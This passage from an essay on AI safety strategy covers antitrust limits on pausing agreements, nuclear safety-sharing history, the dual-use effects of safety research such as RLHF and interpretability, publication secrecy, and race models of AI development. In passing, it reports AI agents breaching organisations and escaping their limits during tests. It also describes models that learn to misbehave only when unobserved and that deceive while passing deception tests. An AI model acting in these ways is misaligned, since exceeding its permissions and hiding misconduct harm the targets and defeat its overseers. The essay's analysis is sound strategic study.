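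The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, and Anthropic announced its own breaches at the end of that month. Either the companies exchanged no warning in the three months after April, or a warning failed to prevent a worse accident. Anthropic may not have known in April what its models had done. In that case, its first problem was noticing the accident, and an agreement to share information would not have helped.

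### How competition law gets in the way

Companies that want to cooperate on safety have to consider antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

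Under US antitrust law, a restrictive agreement between competitors can only be justified by its benefits to competition, which is a problem for people whose purpose is to avoid a catastrophe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings.

Felstead applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for coordinated pausing. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and similar models, and the other developers do the same until they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on how they arrange this:

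- If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause together, a court may well see an agreement to restrict output and condemn it without weighing its benefits.
- If each company separately promises an independent auditor that it will pause when any company's model fails, the arrangement may still look like a joint restriction. Objective tests and a truly independent auditor would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
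- If a law requires them to pause, they break no antitrust law by obeying it.

OpenAI's charter may raise the same problem. In it, OpenAI promises that if a careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Companies rarely promise in writing to back another team. OpenAI could decide to stop competing on its own, but helping would presumably need the other company's consent, and Felstead thinks a court might then see an illegal agreement. He adds that the charter doesn't define a careful project or what counts as close, so OpenAI may never have to keep the promise.

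Even companies that would probably win an antitrust case have reason to be nervous. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys-general and private parties can all sue, and private parties bring most of the cases. In 2024, the two federal agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on how competitors could work together. Anthropic asked the government that year to clarify what AI companies may do together for safety. Felstead suggests new guidance, or laws modeled on existing ones that protect joint research.

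Antitrust law doesn't explain why companies are slow to copy each other's published policies, because publishing a safety method or reading one doesn't involve an agreement between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models under current law. The law most restricts agreements to pause or delay a release, which would also cost the companies most. A company that doesn't want to make such an agreement can use the law as an excuse.

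### What the United States told other nuclear powers

Governments have faced a similar choice about whether to share safety technology with rivals much more dangerous than a competing company. An accidental nuclear explosion in one country could start a war that destroys others, so it seems obvious that the most experienced country should teach the rest how to prevent such accidents. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought any country with the bomb "should be helped" to lock its weapons against unauthorised use, whether it was India, Pakistan, China or Iran.

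The United States has not consistently followed this advice. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, studied four cases:

| Country and period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | Shared it |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld it |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared it |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld it |

The technologies were safety devices, which prevent accidents, and security devices, which prevent unauthorised use. One safety device is a sensor that can keep a warhead from exploding unless it has gone through the movements of a real flight, so that it won't go off if it falls from a truck. The best-known security device is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code.

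Other scholars had explained the mixed record by the risks to the United States. Helping a country with its bombs might look like approval of them, encourage the country to handle them less cautiously, or be unpopular in the United States. Ding accepts that these concerns matter but thinks they leave out the technology itself.

A simple lock is easy to explain. Once Soviet engineers knew that the Americans put coded locks on their nuclear weapons, and roughly how the locks worked, they could design their own. A more advanced lock is part of the weapon, so an American engineer who wants to help a foreign colleague fit one must either learn how the foreign warhead works or reveal how the American one does. Each government treats its warhead design as one of its most closely guarded secrets. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that engineers learned it through practice and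 can't fully write it down. They have to pass it on in person, by answering questions and looking at what the other side has tried.

Ding thinks this is why complex technology requires regular exchange between engineers. People who have worked together for years learn what they can safely discuss, and trust each other enough to help without giving away secrets or suspecting a trick. American and Russian weapons scientists built this kind of relationship after the Cold War, but the Americans had no comparable one with weapons scientists in China or Pakistan.

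China seems to have been interested. Siegfried Hecker, another former director of Los Alamos, took part in the American exchanges with both Russia and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that China was "eager to learn". If Ding is right, this interest and decades of civil cooperation were still not enough for the most sensitive devices.

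Four cases are too few to settle whether Ding's explanation is right, and politics could explain much of the pattern. In the 1990s the United States was on good terms with Russia and very afraid that someone would steal a Russian bomb. Those two facts could account for both the regular exchanges and the decision to share. Relations with China were worse, and by 1999 accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs had caused an uproar in Washington. Separating Ding's explanation from the political one would require a case in which two hostile countries had close technical ties, or two friendly ones had none.

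His distinction is still useful for AI, because safety methods also differ in how deeply they are built into the system. A set of test questions is like the simple lock. A company can publish it, and a rival in Beijing can run it right away without revealing anything. Training a model to be honest is more like the advanced device, because engineers may need to compare training data, failed experiments and the details of models that neither company has released to find out why a method works at one company and fails at another.

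Unlike weapons scientists, AI engineers can change employers. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, he took years of tacit knowledge with him, and no government had to approve. But American safety researchers rarely go to work for DeepSeek or Alibaba, so this route is weakest between the United States and China, where it would be most needed. A Chinese laboratory would have to rely mainly on published papers to learn the methods that reach furthest into a system, which Yudkowsky expected to matter most.

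## How sharing safety knowledge can speed up unsafe projects

A published safety paper reaches careless developers as well as careful ones, and nobody can make either group use it only for safety. Much safety knowledge is dual use: it makes systems both safer and more capable. A safety method may also improve the product, and an insight into how models work may suggest a better design. Safety work can also do harm without passing on technical knowledge. A warning about AGI may lead someone to build it, and visible safety research may lead the public to think there is less to worry about.

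The harm from publishing a result depends on how soon others would have found it. If other researchers would have found it in six months, publishing now gives both careless and careful developers six extra months to use it. If they would have found it in two weeks, both groups gain only two weeks. People often defend publishing by saying that somebody else was about to make the same discovery. That makes the decision less important, but it doesn't justify publishing, because it reduces the benefit as well as the harm.

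### A safety method that improves the product

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human preferences. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported that people preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until early 2021, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had never expected the simple version to be enough, because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and an AI might behave well until it is too late to stop it. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the basic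 method working so that people could study how it failed and build better methods on it.

Christiano's "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Safety researchers were a small part of the field, and few of them were trying to speed it up. Companies could also get nearly the same result as RLHF by training models to imitate good answers. He thought avoiding RLHF would have gained little time anyway, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly once they noticed their mistake.

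Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano thought the free, simple chat interface mattered more, as did how few people had noticed how good language models had become. He expected a model trained on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

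The evidence on how much RLHF improved OpenAI's models was mixed. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had run small Turing tests on the older model and found ChatGPT much better at conversation. OpenAI may also have given the newer model different training data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

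A critic then pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened some of its users in February 2023. An outside researcher guessed that Microsoft had trained it on examples without using RLHF. If so, the critic argued, the next best method had failed to produce a sellable product. This is weak evidence because it depends on that guess, and because Microsoft kept the chatbot running by limiting the length of conversations.

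The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its cause. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano guessed that an increase of this size could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that without the ChatGPT release AGI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go more directly into AGI than most AI investment, and should count three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives a speed-up of three to ten weeks.

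They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI.

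Another critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. His logic is right, but his defence then depends on how much safety researchers gained from having RLHF early, and he gave no estimate of that gain to compare with his estimate of the days lost.

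### How closely safety scores follow capability

The RLHF dispute is partly about whether making a model safer is different from making it more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the two are related. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and zero would mean they were unrelated.

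RLHF trains models to satisfy human preferences, and scores on two benchmarks of this quality closely followed general capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by a language model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models. The correlations with training compute were almost the same. A company could therefore raise these scores just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

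For comparison, the average correlation between the ability tests was 67.5%. The researchers concluded that the preference benchmarks differed little from ordinary ability tests. This comparison slightly exaggerates their point, because a score combined from twelve tests is less noisy than a single test and should correlate better with almost anything related to ability. The models also dated from early 2024 or before and were much weaker than today's, so the exact figures may have changed.

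The measurements show that more capable models tend to get better safety scores. This could happen even if a particular safety method had no effect on capability, so the measurements do not show that every method for improving a safety score also improves capability. To find out whether a method is dual use, a researcher has to train the same model with and without it and compare the safety and capability scores. A low correlation between the two scores doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, since the benchmark could measure something unrelated to either capability or safety.

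### An insight that suggests a better design

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and might one day reveal that a model is deceiving people even though it passes every behavioural test. But an engineer who understands how a machine works can usually improve it, and the same may be true of neural networks.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), a language model design that researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published in December 2022. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. H3's designers based simple recall tasks on this work and found that state space models, an alternative to transformers, did badly on them. They built H3 by adding parts that could do the recall, and it came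 close to a transformer at predicting text.

One commenter on the case thought H3 should change few people's minds, because everyone already knew that papers like it existed. Another cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that clever designs usually lose to simple methods with more computing power. Commenters acknowledged some exceptions, including attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer. However, Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, went on to co-design Mamba, a related architecture that several companies have since combined with transformers.

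More recent work has improved transformers directly. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* attributes many fundamental improvements to years of research on attention. For example, researchers found that models direct a surprising amount of attention to the first few words of a text, whatever those words are. By keeping these words in memory, developers can run a model steadily on much longer texts. The essay recommends that interpretability researchers look for a clear path from analysis to improvement. If they succeed, their work will become more useful to everyone who builds models, including people who don't care about safety.

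Interpretability researchers disagree about what to publish. Some want to publish almost everything, because they think the field needs many more people and that trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse it. They also point out that most advances in AI have come from trial and error, not from detailed understanding of a network. Others answer that interpretability has rarely helped capabilities because it doesn't yet work very well. They think anyone who understood a model well enough to rule out deception would probably also understand how to build a better one.

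The second group has the better argument about the future, because the harmlessness of small findings is weak evidence that a large one would be harmless too. A researcher could publish fifty papers describing minor parts of a network without harm, and then publish one that halves the cost of training. H3's designers might have found the weakness in state space models without Anthropic's work, since recall is an obvious thing to test. The interpretability finding probably saved them some time, but nobody has estimated how much.

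### A warning that attracts entrants

Karnofsky, who had spent years persuading people to take AI risk seriously, explained how such efforts can backfire in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. Suppose you want to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. You start with its power, because nobody will worry about AI they think is weak. Your friend understands that part first and quickly tries to make sure the right people build AI first.

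Karnofsky calls this the competition frame, which focuses on who builds powerful AI, while the caution frame focuses on whether everyone will lose because developers move too fast. He had seen people adopt the competition frame in several significant cases, which he wouldn't name. He was especially worried about national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of other countries and much less used to thinking about dangers that threaten all countries at once.

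The early history of the AI companies provides an example of safety warnings encouraging AGI development. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book warning about advanced AI, and said that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised the book in early 2015, and by the end of that year he and Musk had co-founded OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman wrote that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

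Altman had an obvious reason to enjoy saying this about a severe critic of his company, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Institute's circle. Few investors at the time would listen to anyone who talked about AGI, so without that meeting DeepMind might have started later or stayed smaller. The warnings probably mattered less after 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins and large technology companies had commercial reasons to hire people who could build them.

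Karnofsky thinks a world in which nobody had tried to raise awareness would be worse than ours, so he doesn't conclude that people should stop giving warnings. He expects that such a world would have more time before dangerous AI but almost no one working on the problem. He advises warning people that AI could turn against those who build it, because this gives even a selfish listener a reason to slow down. Saying only that AI is important, or dangerous in some general way, makes it sound like a powerful weapon that a country should want to have first.

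That message is also harder to explain, because the listener has to understand how a system could acquire dangerous goals and hide them. Karnofsky recommends long conversations with people one knows over slogans that spread quickly. Such conversations limit how many people a warning can reach, and people who understand it may still simplify it when they pass it on.

### Safety work that reassures people

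Visible safety work might weaken the pressure on companies to be careful. Some critics argue that AI companies' safety teams do more to make AI look safe than to make it safe. A chatbot that refuses to help with a bomb seems under control, so customers buy it, investors fund a larger one and legislators turn to other problems. If nobody knows how to control the larger system, the researchers who trained the chatbot to refuse have helped cause a disaster.

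Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a 50% chance that public pressure will produce a law that halves the risk. The expected risk is then 7.5%. Now suppose a safety team reduces the original risk to 9%, but its success makes people less worried. If the chance of the law falls to 40%, the expected risk is 7.2%, so the team has still made the public safer. If the chance falls to 30%, the expected risk is about 7.7%, and the public would have been slightly safer without the team.

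Anthropic's former pledge on pausing may be a real example. Some people may have taken jobs at the company, or stopped asking for laws, because of the pledge, which turned out to be weaker than it looked. But nobody knows whether a law would otherwise have passed.

There are several objections to the argument:

- Outsiders can hardly judge the quality of a safety team. If a talented researcher refuses to join, the company will hire someone less talented and look just as responsible. The public would be equally reassured, and the systems would be less safe.
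- Imperfect methods may keep AI under control long enough for it to help with the harder research. In that case the real benefit of the team's work could be much greater than the critics suppose.
- Safety work can also alarm people. Anthropic told the public in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations, which hardly made the company look safe. A team that monitors dangerous capabilities may produce more news of this kind. Critics reply that a company can use such a team as an advertisement for how powerful its systems are.

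Christiano responded to a similar criticism of RLHF, that it hides a model's faults and gives people a false sense of security. He thought that without it, companies would find other quick ways to hide the same faults, and that his critics were too optimistic about how much superficial problems would push developers towards deeper solutions. He seems right about small embarrassments, such as a rude chatbot, but OpenAI's long pause after its agents escaped their limits suggests that serious accidents push developers harder.

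False reassurance is most dangerous when a safety measure hides a problem without fixing it. Karnofsky describes a future in which worrying incidents lead developers to train their systems better, the incidents become rarer and people conclude that AI is safe. But the systems may have learned to misbehave only when nobody can catch them. Publishing a test for deception can contribute to this, because a developer can train its model until it passes the test but still deceives people in ways the test doesn't cover.

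### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more, and his answer depends on what they share.

| What a developer shares | Main effects | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Others can use the methods and find mistakes in them | Good, if little else leaks out |
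| Algorithms and source code | Research spreads faster and rivals catch up | Harmful to safety late in a race |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments can prepare, but rivals may hurry | Mixed |
| Goals, values and governance | Rivals can trust one another more | Generally good |

He worries about sharing source code mainly because it makes developers more equal. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers can differ only in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader with close rivals would lose its place if it stopped to design and test the controls for a finished AI, or if it used a safe design that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. With a large lead, it could use the slower design for a while and look for a better one.

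Bostrom also thought a general move towards openness could speed up capabilities more than safety. Safety researchers already shared much of their work, so they had less to gain. But outsiders may be especially useful to safety research. A developer soon finds out if its AI can't do something, but can easily fool itself into thinking the AI is safe. Outsiders also have less financial interest in whether the AI is found to be safe.

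The timing of publication matters too. If advanced AI is far away, an algorithm invented today will have spread everywhere before the final stage of the race, whether or not its inventor publishes it. A project could therefore publish freely at first and become secretive later. But Bostrom noted that this would defeat one purpose of openness, which is to assure everyone that they will share in the benefits. Early openness gives little assurance if the project can stop publishing whenever it likes.

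OpenAI followed roughly this course. It chose a name and public image that stressed openness, but warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. In 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training method, citing competition and safety.

Bostrom approves of sharing safety methods on the condition that they don't reveal too much else. RLHF doesn't meet that condition, because any developer who learned this safety method from the InstructGPT paper also learned how to make a better product.

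### Why the most optimistic person publishes

Anyone who knows of a discovery that is dangerous to publish may be able to release it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too much publication even if everyone is unselfish and unbiased. Some people will underestimate the value of publishing and others will overestimate it, and the person who overestimates it most will go ahead.

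In their model, publication has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a probability p, about 16%, of wrongly thinking that publication would be good. If N people decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

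The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, faced this situation in 1939. He noticed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments and could release the same information. When war broke out, he decided that a German bomb was likely enough to justify speaking, and he told colleagues. This began the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he made a mistake.

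The paper's remedy is for each person to be more reluctant to act alone. People can discuss the decision, though this may be impossible if they don't know who else has made the discovery. They can also correct their own judgement by imagining that everyone else has decided against publishing, and asking whether they would still go ahead. If good and bad initiatives are equally common, and the errors in people's estimates vary as much as the true values do, two people should each publish only if it seems worth at least 0.54 on the same scale, and four people only if it seems worth at least 1.

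*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* emphasises that the curse doesn't affect every group of people acting independently, since those who know about it can allow for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, noting that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. People who acted without permission have often done good, and a scientist who waited for general agreement might never publish an unpopular truth.

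The same mathematics applies to vetoes. If five people must all approve a paper whose true value is +1, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it. A laboratory that gives every reviewer a veto will therefore suppress many useful safety results. A majority vote would be better in both cases. With the same individual error rates, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. This assumes that the five judge independently, but people in the same office seldom do.

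### What happened when developers stopped publishing

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. It feared that its insights would help developers build more capable AI, and it wanted its researchers to be able to pursue an idea without first deciding whether it would be safe to share.

MIRI's policy of keeping its research secret lasted several years. By the end of 2020 its leaders had judged that the research had largely failed, which suggests that the secrecy prevented little harm. Meanwhile, companies made rapid progress with language models, apparently without needing MIRI's ideas. But outsiders can't check how dangerous the unpublished results were, or how many people might have built on them.

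Several experts McLean interviewed criticised this kind of secrecy. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, thought it was a sign that the results were weak. She argued that secret research gets little criticism from people with other points of view, and that a group with impressive results would be more tempted to share them. Her second reason is less convincing, since a group that fears its results is unlikely to publish them just because they are impressive. Adam Gleave, another interviewee, thought AI safety researchers had been wrong to create hype about AI, but still wanted many groups to be less secretive.

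The leading companies now keep most of their work on capabilities private, mainly for commercial reasons. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish such work because it does not want to speed up progress. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made publication harder and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Some staff also told the newspaper that the company had blocked papers that might embarrass it. Such rules can block papers that report safety problems as easily as papers that reveal trade secrets.

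The companies still publish a good deal about safety. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly argued for preserving developers' ability to read the reasoning that models write before answering. Anthropic's 2026 policy also requires it to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. This pattern is fairly close to what Bostrom recommended, though much of it is due to commercial interest.

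Secrecy about capabilities doesn't last long. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length, without publishing its training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper describing its method. A delay of about four months may matter near the end of the race to AGI, but secrecy won't keep a powerful idea from careless developers for years.

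### Deciding whether to publish

A researcher with a new result can first ask who it would help. Some results help only people who are trying to be safe. For example, a warning about a faulty test, like the ones behind Anthropic's break-ins, will not help anyone train a stronger model, so the researcher should tell every company at once. But a finding that makes training cheaper helps every developer, and probably helps the careless ones most because they will spend the whole saving on a larger model.

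A researcher can estimate how much unsafe projects would gain from a training method by comparing a model trained with it to one trained without it, on tests of both safety and general ability. The researcher also has to guess how soon others would find the same result. If several groups are close, withholding it for a month achieves little. If nobody else is working on it, the decision to publish matters much more and shouldn't rest on one person's judgement. Colleagues who know the result and have no stake in publishing it should have a say.

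Finally, the researcher can consider sharing the result with fewer people. It might go first to a few trusted colleagues, then to the safety teams of the main companies, and only later to a specialist forum or a conference. Publication is almost impossible to reverse, so it makes sense to start with a small group, since the researcher can always publish later. However, newcomers, academics and developers in other countries have to wait, and some of them might have found a serious mistake.

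RLHF would have been difficult to restrict to a small circle of developers. Its value for safety depended on many developers using it, and each of them would also have gained a better product. The circle could have kept the method private for a time, but then most of the models people used would have been trained without it.

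## What race models say about concentrating resources in one team

A method that every developer can use, as RLHF turned out to be, also affects how close the developers are to one another. A developer with a close rival has more reason to skimp on safety. Researchers study this with race models, in which they assign each team a payoff for winning, losing or suffering a disaster, then work out what each team would do if it cared only about its payoff. Such a model can show which assumptions a strategy depends on, though it can't predict what OpenAI or DeepSeek will do next year. People who back one team want to widen the gap between first place and second, so they need to know whether a wider gap makes the winner safer.

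### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model that many later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can beat a more capable rival by taking fewer precautions. For example, a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2 scores 0.4 and beats a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.3.

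The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the loser took, so the risk in this example is 80%.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, so their e was presumably close to 1.

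Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader's safety follows in a few steps:

1. The leader chooses safety s, so its score is c − s.
2. The second team has capability c − Δ. To win, it must choose a safety level below s − Δ.
3. Winning this way gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. Conceding gives it (1 − e)s.
4. It prefers to concede if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
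5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

A funder could use the same rule to decide whom to support. If enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, adding 0.3 to the leader's capability widens the gap to 0.5 and lowers the risk from 80% to 50%. Giving the same support to the second team puts it only 0.1 ahead of the old leader and raises the risk to 90%. In a two-team race, helping the team that is behind makes the outcome safer only if that team ends up with a bigger lead than the old leader had.

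The e in the formula is the second team's enmity. The leader's good intentions don't affect the result, because a leader that wants to win can be only as safe as its rival allows. The model therefore weakens the case for backing a team because of its character. Funding helps by making the team stronger, and would help just as much if it went to a less principled team with the same lead.

The race model is too pessimistic about the companies' conduct so far. The top two AI models on Epoch AI's index were almost level in June 2026, which under the race model would imply almost no safety. But their makers have tested AI models, trained them to refuse harmful requests and delayed some releases. The companies may believe that less is at stake for now, or they may have reasons to be safe that the race model omits, such as customers and the law.

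### Making defeat less costly

In the formula, safety depends on the gap (Δ) divided by enmity (e), so widening the gap has the same effect as reducing enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study another way to reduce enmity. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then matters less because the winner keeps less of the prize. If the winner gives away a share τ, and a firm thinks that giving away the whole prize would be a fraction d as bad as a disaster, effective enmity becomes e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

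If firms promise half the prize and d is 0.4, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. A leader with a gap of 0.2 can then choose safety of 0.32, which lowers the risk from 80% to 68%. Bova and his colleagues found that firms gain most from such a promise when the race is most dangerous. They also admit that a winner might become powerful enough to break the promise and obstruct the courts. A funder that backs one team could at least ask it to make the promise before it has a commanding lead.

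### More teams, and mergers between them

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall at any point between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is 1, the capabilities of n teams divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the average gap between the top two teams is 1/(n + 1). With enmity of 1, this is also the leader's average safety, so the average risk is n/(n + 1), or 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The paper's formula for this case, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), gives the same numbers.

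A higher µ means talent and resources matter more relative to cutting corners. If µ rises to 2, the average gap between two teams doubles and the risk falls to 42%.

The benefit of a merger depends on which teams merge. With five teams, µ of 1 and enmity of 1, merging the top two makes the old third team the leader's nearest rival. The average gap between the leader and its nearest rival then doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, and the risk falls from 83% to 67%, even if the merged team is no more capable than the old leader. Merging the fourth and fifth teams doesn't change the risk unless the merged team is strong enough to challenge the top two.

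### What teams know about their rivals

Armstrong and his co-authors also considered teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level, or the maximum of 1 if µ/(en) is higher.

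If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. A stronger team can therefore be safer. The average risks that follow from the paper's formulas are:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
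| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A race in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, is never more dangerous than one in which teams know only their own capability or everyone's. Whether teams should know one another's capabilities depends on the race. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that knows it is ahead by 0.5 in capability can be completely safe, while one that has to guess its lead never goes above a safety level of 0.67. When enmity is high and capability matters more, secrecy is safer. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if every team is weak. If capabilities are public, a leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, however strong both are.

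Secrecy can also reverse the effect of adding teams, because a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. When µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) argued that the result about high enmity depends on an extreme assumption. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is only slightly ahead. A real technology race involves luck, because two companies may bet on different methods and the weaker one may choose the better method.

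They therefore made victory probabilistic and added a number, m, for how decisive a small advantage is. In a common version of this formula, a team whose score is higher by g wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mg)), where e is about 2.718. If g is 0.1, the stronger team wins 73% of the time when m is 10 and almost always when m is 100. The original model is the case where m is infinite.

In the model, public information leads teams that are far apart to compete less and teams that are close to cut safety to win. The second effect can dominate when a tiny advantage is enough to win. When luck plays a larger part, cutting corners helps less, and most teams respond to public information by becoming safer. Teams that don't know where they stand keep taking risks. The peer-reviewed version, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), concludes that public information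 is less risky than private information except when races are highly decisive.

This result holds on average, but AI companies are in the less favorable case because public tests keep showing that their rivals are close. Publishing better measurements would calm the race only if they revealed a large gap, which might happen if one company had a much stronger unreleased model.

Emery and his colleagues modeled races in which the losers can also cause disasters. The more the overall risk depends on the losers, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners. Each team also has less reason to take precautions if it can rely on the others'. If a losing team's system can cause a catastrophe after the careful team has won, a lead protects people much less than the original model suggests.

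### When a laggard gambles

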